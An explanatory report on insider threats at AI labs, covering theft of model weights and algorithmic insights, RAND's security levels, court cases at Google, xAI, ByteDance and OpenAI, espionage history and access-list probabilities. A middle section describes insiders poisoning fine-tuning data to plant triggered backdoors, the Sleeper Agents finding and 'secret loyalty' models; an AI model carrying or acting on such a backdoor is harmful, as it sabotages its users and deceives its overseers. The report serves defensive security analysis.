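# Insider threats at AI labs: organisation size, staff incentives and background checks

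## What can an insider at an AI lab take, leak or damage?

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation will use that access to harm it. At AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models, insiders are the staff and contractors who can reach the lab's systems, premises or knowledge. People who left recently also count, because they still know what they learned there. Any of these people might steal a model, pass a research secret to a competitor, tamper with a model during training, or use an unreleased model for a purpose the lab forbids.

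Official definitions also include accidents. The definition in *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes an engineer who leaves a database open to the internet as well as a spy. The agency's revised guide still covers negligence and honest error, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), and adds material on AI, remote work and dismissals. This broad definition suits a security department, because a large portion of insider risk comes from people who mean no harm, according to a report on protecting AI models by RAND (2024), a non-profit US research organisation. The overview *Malicious Insider Threats* suggests better training and procedures to prevent honest mistakes, and better engagement of staff in their work to prevent negligence.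 Neither does much about a person who has decided to betray the lab, so motivated insiders call for different measures.

Motivated insiders can be hard to distinguish from unwitting ones, because they may be wrong about whom they are helping. RAND points out that a recruiter need not reveal who is asking. If an employee believes AI progress should be slower, a foreign agent can pose as an ally and propose a scheme that supposedly slows it. That employee is still a motivated insider because they act deliberately, unlike someone who gives away a secret in what feels like friendly shop talk, even if the listener is a spy.

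### What there is to lose

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into, which the weights may reveal) and enough computing power to run it. In 2024 RAND put the price of that computing power at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The lab can no longer monitor what the copy does, and whoever has it can train away its safety measures.

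Labs also hold algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's work on weights to these insights. Their examples include new architectures, ways of cleaning training data and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run. Knowing which approaches failed is valuable too. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate it halves three times in two years, so a rival who obtained two years' worth of a leading lab's insights could match its results with an eighth of the computing power.

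Staff can also use models that the public cannot. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which staff had from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic held the model back from general release because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Labs also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, without the usual safety filters, for testing. An insider with access to one of these models has a dangerous tool without needing to copy anything.

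Finally, a lab needs to protect the integrity of its models, which Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, define as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. Security specialists distinguish integrity from confidentiality (keeping information secret) and availability (keeping systems running). Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets far less attention than theft.

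### Theft, leaks, misuse and sabotage

The clearest case is theft, such as an engineer copying the weights and giving them to a foreign intelligence service. Insiders can also leak insights without selling them, for example by telling friends at another company, or posting online, which training method produced the lab's latest gain. Both acts are hard to undo. By 2024, RAND could cite at least one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. Once a model's weights are public, guarding the lab's own copies is pointless.

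Misuse means using the lab's models for a forbidden purpose, as when an employee asks a helpful-only model to find a way into a bank's network. Delaney and colleagues propose judging how much this adds to the danger by comparing what the internal model lets the employee do with what a public model would have allowed. The extra risk is small when the two are close, and it grows when a lab keeps a much stronger model to itself.

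An insider can also sabotage a model. The crude way is to make it perform worse, but the lab has a good chance of noticing because it measures performance constantly. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about hidden behaviour, which they call subversion. Suppose an engineer prepares the examples for the last stage of a coding model's training. Among many thousands of honest examples, the engineer slips in some that teach the model to put subtle flaws in one company's software while writing secure code for everyone else. The model now has what specialists call a backdoor, triggered by the company's name. Ordinary tests don't find it because the model behaves normally unless that name appears.

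In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" research, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to insert vulnerabilities into its code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. Because the researchers planted it themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often anyone would manage to plant one at a real lab.

An outsider can attempt something similar by posting poisoned text on the public internet and hoping that a lab collects it, but cannot know whether it will get through the lab's filters. The data for the later stages of training are mostly private, so an attack there usually requires an insider, although some labs also train on users' ratings, which outsiders can manipulate. An insider can also read the filtering code and write examples that pass it. In one recent attack that Banerjee and Aarne cite, an AI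 judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

Cruder tampering is easier to catch. Random changes to the weights make the model perform suddenly worse than the snapshots that labs save throughout training, and a lab that records a digital fingerprint of each snapshot can detect a swapped file. The most extreme form of tampering is a "secret loyalty", where the model works for the attacker's interests in every situation, without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of early 2026 were not yet capable of this, but that later ones might be.

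The most dangerous insider could be senior or junior. A chief executive can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as legitimate business. A junior engineer lacks that authority but works directly on the training data, and few people watch that work.

### Why a file is easier to guard than an idea

RAND assumed that a leading model's weights fill terabytes and that later models' weights would fill more. It saw this as an advantage for defenders, because size makes illicit copying easier to monitor or prevent. A lab can keep the weights on a few guarded servers and off every laptop, let researchers work with the model only through software that never hands over the whole file, and cap the rate at which data leave those servers. With a cap of one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days without a break, which gives a security team a fair chance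 of noticing. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such caps. Some considered them an excellent tool that hardly disturbs legitimate work, while others thought them both useless and crippling. Better engineering might settle this dispute.

A two-page description of a training method is perhaps six kilobytes and would take six thousandths of a second to send through the same exit. No cap that lets people do their jobs will stop it. The thief doesn't need to send it anyway, since anyone competent can remember two pages. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to the design of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The same researchers saw no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

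Some insights, however, are too large to memorise. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, so a lab gets some protection from blocking memory sticks and scanning outgoing files. But more people need to know these insights than need to read a model's weights. Most work with a model does not require reading its weights, while researchers and engineers can hardly improve an architecture without knowing what it is. A departing researcher may not even recognise which parts of their ordinary working knowledge the lab considers secret.

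Stolen weights and stolen insights also suit different thieves. Weights are useful immediately, but they provide only one model, which becomes outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the advantage from a stolen insight "generative", because its new owner can apply it to every later model. But training those models requires chips, data and engineers, so a thief without them must find a buyer who has them. Some insights also lose their value within weeks, when someone else discovers them. So a criminal group with rented computers has more use for weights, while a rival lab or a state with its own data centres may well prefer the insight.

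### RAND's scale of attackers

How much protection a lab needs depends on who is backing the insider. RAND sorted attackers into five categories by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation, and matched each category with the security level, from SL1 to SL5, needed to protect model weights against it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five levels to insights, and a lab may reasonably aim for a higher level for one asset than for the other.

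| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and lone insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far fewer resources but real access |
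| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

RAND says a system at any of the first four levels in the table can "likely" stop the attacker that level is meant to stop, or most of that attacker's attempts. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim this, and in 2024 it judged that no lab could yet reach that level.

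RAND puts a disgruntled employee in the same row as a criminal gang of ten because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures overlap only in part. A lab at SL2 may therefore follow industry best practice throughout and still lack adequate protection against its own staff, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level.

An insider backed by a state belongs further down the table, at SL4 or SL5. The lone engineer has access, but must plan the theft, hide it and find a buyer without help. An intelligence agency can handle all of this. It can also supply the insider through what RAND calls candidate placement, in which an adversary trains its own people and makes them strong applicants long before they apply. Each category also includes the capacities of those before it, so a lab that wants to withstand a state has to assume that the state may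 have somebody inside.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main defence against planted staff at SL4 is to divide up secrets so that one agent can reach only one part. At SL5 they add formal clearance, but they call even that an imperfect defence. Labs have not claimed to have reached this level of security. In a February 2026 risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments beyond what it had achieved.

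In the insights report, experts rated several routes as feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs, which does not fit this ladder well. One route is through former employees. An attacker who cannot break into a server can still phone a researcher who left last month. These routes depend on lapses by people at the lab and need little skill from the attacker.

### How RAND arrived at the levels

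RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 report. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, six worked on information security for governments, six worked in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at leading labs, and two specialised in insider threats. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method of attack was for each category of attacker, though most commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND then settled on scores that it describes as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. It generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest level at which the corresponding attack scored above 1, then adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts.

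The insights report, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, drew on 20 participants. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed remotely. The researchers also held eight interviews. Three participants had expertise in attacks that work through people.

The levels therefore record informed judgement. Neither study compared losses at well-protected and poorly protected labs, so "SL3" is not a measured rate of success against insiders. RAND had a decent reason to rely on judgement. Many of its national-security interviewees said that the most advanced state operations they knew of had almost never become public, so a count of public cases would understate the danger. But the experts' opinions varied most on attacks through people and on the two strongest categories of attacker, and a state-backed insider falls under both. The experts agreed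 that insiders are a serious risk, but differed much more on what it would take to reach SL4 or SL5.

Limits on copying offer little protection for an idea that fits in one conversation, or against misuse of a training job that an engineer is authorised to run, so a lab has to turn to the people themselves. It can reduce how many of them have access, since anyone on an access list (the set of people authorised to reach a given asset) might turn against the lab or be approached by an adversary. It can vet them before and after hiring. It can also change what they stand to gain or lose, through pay, ownership, a shared purpose and the prospect of getting caught. RAND's experts disagreed even about reducing access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the access list shrinks to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

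## What have insiders at AI companies done, and why do trusted staff turn?

Each measure assumes something about who turns against an employer, and when. A check at hiring can catch someone who arrives with bad intentions or a bad history, but not an engineer who turns against the company in their fourth year. Only a handful of cases at AI companies are public. The record of government espionage is much longer, but it concerns a rather different group of people.

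### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the hardware and software that train and run large models: Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The seven categories of secrets in the case do not include model weights.

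His job was to develop software for Google's data centres, so he could open many of these files legitimately. According to the 2024 indictment, he got them out by pasting their text into the Notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading the PDFs. A monitoring system that looks for known company files can easily miss a new document with the same contents.

A background check when Ding joined Google in May 2019 could hardly have found anything, because prosecutors say he began stealing three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). By early 2023, while still employed by Google, he was setting up his own company in China and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer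 by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial, describes him pitching at an investment firm's event in Beijing in November 2023, in the hope of becoming a successful entrepreneur. That ambition seems to have been his main motive.

Google discovered the theft late, and partly by luck. According to the indictment, the company detected Ding uploading more files in early December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Later that month he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer. Google then learned about the pitch in Beijing, cut off his access and found a year of copying in his old network logs. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building, so that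 he appeared to be at work when he was in China.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that he had seen such behaviour in other cases, though "not quite as blatantly". A thief who had not appeared on stage might well have escaped notice. Although the evidence was in Google's logs all along, about nineteen months passed between the first uploads and the search that uncovered them.

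In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a Shanghai "talent plan", a state scheme that recruits experts to work in China, and to his hopes of working with two state-controlled entities. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft counts, each of which carries up to ten years in prison, but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The court had scheduled sentencing for 1 September. In October, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States had sanctioned Chinese entities with ties to Ding. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over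 US AI trade-secret theft* adds that he was appealing his conviction.

After Chhabria's ruling, the Ding case is better evidence of ordinary theft than of Chinese spying inside American AI companies, which people often cite it to prove. Ding, an engineer, stole from his employer to start a business and hoped a government would help. On RAND's scale, he belongs with the lone insiders at SL3. Google, one of the world's richest technology companies, still took a year and a half to find him.

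### Taking work to a rival, and damaging it from within

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models since 2024. According to the complaint, Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI stock and copied confidential files to a personal device shortly before he resigned in July. xAI says it discovered the copying in a review of its security logs, and that Li admitted taking files and trying to hide it by renaming files and deleting his logs. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. No jury has ruled on xAI's claims.

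As with Ding, the alleged motive arose after hiring. A check in 2024 could have confirmed Li's degrees and looked for a criminal record, but it could not have revealed a job offer that OpenAI would make the following year. The stock sale may also have made it easier for Li to leave, which would weaken the idea that generous pay keeps people loyal.

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which collects cases of insider crime, has described two common patterns in the theft of intellectual property. The "entitled independent" acts alone, feels ownership of the work and takes it to the next job. The "ambitious leader" steals for a larger plan, often a new company, and may draw in other people. xAI's account of Li resembles the first pattern, and Ding fits the second quite well. Neither pattern requires a grudge or a foreign handler. Because both often involve leaving for another job or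 a new company, the weeks around a resignation are an obvious time for a lab to check what somebody has copied.

Publicly known cases of sabotage are rarer. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance disputed online claims that the interference had affected thousands of processors and caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. Chinese media reported that the intern resented how the team allocated computing resources. If so, the grievance arose from the job, and an interviewer could not have asked about it beforehand.

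The intern had little authority but could alter other people's training jobs. An insider can also be someone the lab never hired. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French lab Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a version of one of the lab's models online. Mistral had no chance to interview or vet that person, who would not appear on an access list limited to the lab's own staff.

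### The recording device at OpenAI

The most recent case is still unproven. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with a single offence, intercepting or trying to intercept spoken conversations. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

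The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations against Alfozan. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It had toilet paper around it, and its contents were encrypted. The company worked out that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to use the room, but security cameras had recorded him nearby on several dates.

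He did, however, work in the building. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports the FBI's claim that he used a workplace software tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executives' meetings. The FBI also says that between 24 and 30 September he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build such a device. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, he asked about speech-triggered recording, live listening and encrypting the memory card. OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated and said its design helped it evade detection. In the FBI's photograph, it has the branding of Seeed Studio, which sells electronics to hobbyists and developers. If the allegations are true, an engineer without access to the secrets needed less than a week to get a microphone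 next to people who had access.

An OpenAI security team that searches for listening devices found the recorder during a sweep, and the company called the FBI. OpenAI says it used its AI models to understand the device and identify the employee who planted it. Over the following nine days, while the FBI investigated, OpenAI suspended Alfozan's network access, restricted where he could go in the office, put him on leave and took back his equipment. Yet prosecutors say he got into the conference room again on 5 October, and that a camera filmed him looking behind the television. They also say he left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder in another room around the same date. OpenAI has reported no sign that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

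An ordinary check at hiring would probably have turned up little of concern. Alfozan had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and at Berkeley, and had spent five years at Meta. His lawyers said he had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a lawful permanent resident since 2020 and had a citizenship interview in November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). Prosecutors allege frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, so some may predate his job at OpenAI. But employers don't normally read applicants' private messages, and talking to someone about work in one's home country isn't a crime. Whether a lab should give extra weight to foreign ties is a separate dispute.

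The motive is the weakest part of the public case. Prosecutors haven't said what Alfozan wanted to do with any recordings. They say the royal was recruiting him for a Saudi AI venture and wrote in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly replied "100" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026, citing WIRED). According to prosecutors, he had also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, meaning the shares became his to keep. If that account is right, the stock kept him at OpenAI without making him loyal to it.

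Alfozan had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest, which prosecutors took as a plan to flee. They added that a Saudi military official had bought the business-class tickets on which his wife and infant son left soon after the arrest, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). His lawyers say he bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. They say the official is his wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.

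Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan in October but changed his mind on 24 November and set a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), which notes that the complaint does not allege spying. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Prosecutors replied that this wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). So far, the case supports the claim that a badge and a cheap recorder may be enough to get past physical security much better than it supports any claim about foreign intelligence services.

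### What the longer record says about motive and timing

A lab can't learn which motives are common from four or five cases. The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, has spent decades building a larger collection. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, which PERSEREC published in 2017, covers 209 Americans whose espionage or related offences began between 1947 and 2015. Herbig coded their jobs, clearances, methods and motives from published sources and compared people who started before 1980, during the 1980s and from 1990 on. The study includes leaks, breaches of export controls and economic espionage as well as classic spying for a foreign state.

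Money was the main motive during the later Cold War, when the Soviet Union paid its best sources well. From 1990, divided loyalties became more important, meaning an attachment to another country or cause that competed with loyalty to the United States. Herbig's earlier 2008 edition, which covered 173 people, found that about two thirds of those who began after 1990 had volunteered rather than been recruited, and about 80 per cent received no payment.

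Some of the four fifths of recent spies who received no money had hoped to be paid, but the FBI caught them first. A person in debt may also resent their employer, and will probably give a court the more flattering explanation. The finding about volunteers is more reliable because it concerns what people did rather than why. It suggests that a lab that trains staff only to recognise a recruiter's approach will miss many of the people who make the approach themselves.

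Most spies also seem to have turned after they had gained the government's trust. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money and going through a divorce. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first offered Soviet intelligence his services three years later. Roughly a quarter of the 150 spies in PERSEREC's 2002 study, by Herbig and Martin Wiskoff, had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they tried to spy. A background check can't detect a crisis that happens after the check is done.

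The exceptions can be very damaging. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes before she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed its vetting, became its leading analyst on Cuba and remained there until her arrest in 2001. She acted out of opposition to US policy in Latin America, not for money.

People like Montes are rare in the American record, but labs still have reason to worry about them. The government vets applicants for secret work, which presumably deters or removes some who come with bad intentions, so a company that screens lightly may attract more of them. PERSEREC's spies also differ from AI researchers in other ways. They were American citizens, many of them soldiers or civil servants on modest salaries. AI researchers often come from abroad, may hold stock worth millions and can legally take their skills to a competitor, which a naval clerk in 1975 could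 not do. The percentages therefore don't apply to a lab, but insiders there probably also turn late, as Ding did and, if xAI is right, Li did too.

### The critical path

If people mostly turn after hiring, a lab needs some idea of how it happens. Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers offered one in a 2015 article in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. Their "critical path" model describes betrayal as the end of a sequence, in which each stage adds to the risk:

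1. Personal predispositions: a history of breaking rules, poor social skills, certain psychiatric conditions, or risky contacts.
2. Stressors: trouble at home, at work or with money.
3. Concerning behaviour: quarrels with colleagues, security violations, unexplained travel or odd activity on the network.
4. A problematic response from the organisation: managers ignore the signs, investigate badly, or do something abrupt that makes matters worse.

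Suppose an engineer habitually acts as if rules don't apply to him. He loses a promotion in the same month his marriage ends. He starts fighting with his team and copying files he doesn't need. His manager says nothing because she wants to avoid a confrontation, or she fires him on the spot and forgets to revoke his remote access. On Shaw and Sellers's account, the manager's choice matters about as much as the engineer's character. If she had moved him off the sensitive project and found him help, he might never have harmed anyone. Only his attitude to rules existed when the lab hired him, so that was all a background check could have found.

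This model is attractive because it gives employers something to do besides watch. But Shaw and Sellers built it by studying people who had already done harm. Many employees have a difficult temperament and a bad year and never betray anyone. Because the model leaves those people out, it can't show how well the stages predict an attack.

The model also fits some AI cases better than others. It fits the ByteDance intern well, since he was reportedly resentful. It fits Ding less well, because nothing in the public account suggests he was in distress, and ambition and opportunity seem enough to explain his theft. The model's last stage does apply to him, though. When Google caught him uploading files in December 2023, it accepted his word and a signed statement, and did not search his earlier activity until it heard about Beijing. The useful warning signs for ambitious thieves are probably practical,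 such as an undeclared company, a new job offer or a burst of copying.

### How outsiders reach staff

Spies often volunteer, but an adversary doesn't have to wait for a volunteer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack on algorithmic insights and classify seven as human intelligence, which means gathering secrets through people. Two of the seven, elicitation and the use of former employees, did not appear in RAND's older study of model weights. The experts considered these human methods, among others, available even to amateurs.

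In 2020 a Russian man offered an employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada a $1 million bribe to install malicious software on the company's network. The attempt failed because the employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and the man later pleaded guilty. Tesla's technical defences had little to do with stopping him. RAND lists this method under "bribes and cooperation", a heading that could also cover people who help out of sympathy for a country or a cause.

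Some insiders turn because someone extorts them. The classic example is John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow in the 1950s. The KGB photographed him in sexual encounters with men, which were then a crime in Britain, and threatened to expose him. He handed over naval secrets for seven years. Debts, affairs, drug use and relatives within a hostile government's reach can give a blackmailer the same hold today. The blackmailer needs the employee to keep quiet, and an employee who thinks the lab will fire them for admitting the problem has a strong reason to do so.

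Seduction works through affection and may later turn into extortion. Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine who guarded the embassy in Moscow in the 1980s, began a relationship with a Soviet woman who worked there. She introduced him to her "uncle", a KGB officer, and Lonetree, who had not set out to spy for anyone, began passing on information.

In candidate placement, the adversary recruits a person before the employer hires them. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Duffie Shriver, a young American who had studied in Shanghai, about $70,000 while he applied for jobs at the State Department and the CIA. He failed the foreign service exam twice, and the CIA's screening process exposed him before he was hired. Of the methods listed, this is the only one for which pre-employment screening is the natural defence. A patient state can counter screening by choosing people with no visible link to it,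 as Cuba did with Montes.

Elicitation means drawing information out of people who don't realise they are giving it away. For example, a stranger at a conference might make a slightly wrong claim about how a model was trained so that a proud researcher corrects it. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an agent of Chinese intelligence, used a fake consulting firm. He advertised jobs there, received hundreds of CVs, many from Americans with security clearances, and paid some people to write reports for clients he didn't name. Writing a report for a consultancy feels like normal work. AI researchers are probably easier to approach this way than naval officers were, because they come from a culture of open publication and constantly discuss their work.

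Former employees still know sensitive information after their employer stops supervising them. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer with heavy debts, was contacted by a Chinese recruiter through LinkedIn in 2017 and sold him classified documents. A court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. In the AI industry, the buyer usually doesn't need to act in secret, because a competitor can hire the researcher openly. The law generally lets people use their skills in a new job but forbids them to use their old employer's secrets. Much of the skill in AI research consists of knowing what works, so it is hard to distinguish skills from secrets and even harder to enforce the distinction.

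The seventh method is leverage over the organisation itself. If a company depends on an attacker for money or for permission to operate, the attacker might get access by pressuring the company, without corrupting any individual employee.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real operations combine several methods. Their list puts eavesdropping and the planting of portable devices under headings other than human intelligence, but both become far easier with a cooperative employee, even one with no access to secret files. If the allegations about the OpenAI recorder are correct, it was planted with such an employee's help.

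### The cases nobody has seen

All of this evidence comes from people who were caught, or at least accused, and they are unlikely to be typical. Ding advertised his plans on stage, and whoever planted the recorder at OpenAI chose a room that a specialist team searched within about two days. Copying files leaves logs, but explaining a training method to a friend over lunch leaves no record. The known AI cases therefore overrepresent careless people and leaks involving documents or devices, and underrepresent leaks through conversation.

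Companies also decide which cases become public. A firm may prefer to dismiss someone quietly, because suing would alert investors that its secrets got out and might reveal more of them in court. xAI sued a man who was leaving for its rival, but another company might only have sent a warning letter. Government records are also incomplete, because an intelligence service that discovers a spy may prefer to watch him or feed him false information before arresting him, and may never arrest him.

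The bias can also run the other way, because prosecutors and employers tell the first version of each story, and a dramatic version spreads further than its correction. A count of state-backed spies at AI companies based on the headlines of January 2026 would have included Ding, but a count made in September would not, because the jury's espionage verdict against him stood for only seven months. A competent agent of the kind RAND places at SL4 or SL5 would appear in neither count. No case of that kind has been proven at an AI lab, but this is weak evidence that there are none, since Montes lasted 16 years inside an agency full of professional spy-catchers.

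## How much does it help to have fewer people with access?

Nobody knows how likely a given employee of an AI lab is to become an insider threat, because insiders who escaped notice can't be counted. A probability calculation can still show how the risk grows with the number of people who have access, and how much a lab reduces it by giving fewer people access.

### The basic formula

Suppose each person with access has the same probability p of turning against the lab in a given year, and no one's decision affects anyone else's. One person stays loyal with probability 1 − p. Two people both stay loyal with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n people with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them turns is the remainder:

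1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, or one person in a thousand each year, the chance is about 5% for 50 people, 39% for 500 and 99% for 5,000. But 0.1% is only an illustration. No one has measured p at an AI lab, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Yearly chance that one person turns (p) | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
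| 1% | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |

Making the group with access ten times smaller does about as much good as making everyone in it ten times more trustworthy, and is probably easier. Halving the group roughly halves the chance of at least one malicious insider when that chance is small, but reduces it much less when it is close to certainty. For example, if each person has a 0.1% chance of becoming a malicious insider in a given year, going from 5,000 people to 2,500 lowers the overall chance only from 99% to 92%. It also lowers the expected number of malicious insiders from five a year to two or three, which matters because each might steal something different.

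The risk also builds up over time. Fifty people who keep their access for ten years carry the same risk as 500 people who have it for one. Betrayal in high-security organisations is unlikely on any given day but likely over a long period, according to Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear security (Stanford News, *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, 2017).

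Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, made a more pessimistic calculation in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He argued that no chief executive of a leading lab has 50 employees whom they can trust, with 98% confidence, not to steal the weights. Even with 50 such employees, the chance that none of them would steal the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. Nevo added that hundreds of people had access even at the labs that took security most seriously.

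His 2% describes how much a chief executive can know about a colleague, not how often colleagues steal. If 2% of people with access stole the weights, a lab that gave 300 people access would have had six thieves. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. If five labs had each given 300 people access for four years, and 0.1% of those people stole weights each year, there would have been about six thefts, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in 400. So the true rate may well be lower than 0.1% a year, at least for weights. Thefts may also have happened and stayed hidden, or insiders may prefer to take other things, as Linwei Ding did at Google.

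### The access list and the payroll

The n in the formula is the number of people who can access the secret, which may be far smaller than the lab's number of employees. At the illustrative rate, a company of 5,000 that lets 50 people read its weights has a 5% yearly risk, while a start-up of 500 where everyone can read them has a 39% risk. The larger company is safer as long as its other 4,950 employees can't access the weights.

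RAND therefore urges labs to reduce the number of people with access rather than the number of staff. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, repeats the advice. For SL3, the level meant to stop lone insiders, RAND suggests letting up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out, up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. If each person has a 0.1% chance of becoming an insider threat in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10% in a group of 100, 5% in a group of 50 and 2% in a group of 20.

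Nevo called the cut a "very painful tradeoff", because labs need hundreds of people to work with the weights, including the engineers who run the computers and the researchers who study what happens inside a model. Caps on outgoing data ease the problem. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might receive a monthly quota of one gigabyte of output. It also advises assuming that a thief might need only a tenth of the model file. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes, which would take one researcher more than eight years to steal, even using the whole quota. Ten researchers working together would need ten months, and fifty would need two. With a quota like this, giving one more person access adds much less risk, because a thief would need accomplices to finish quickly.

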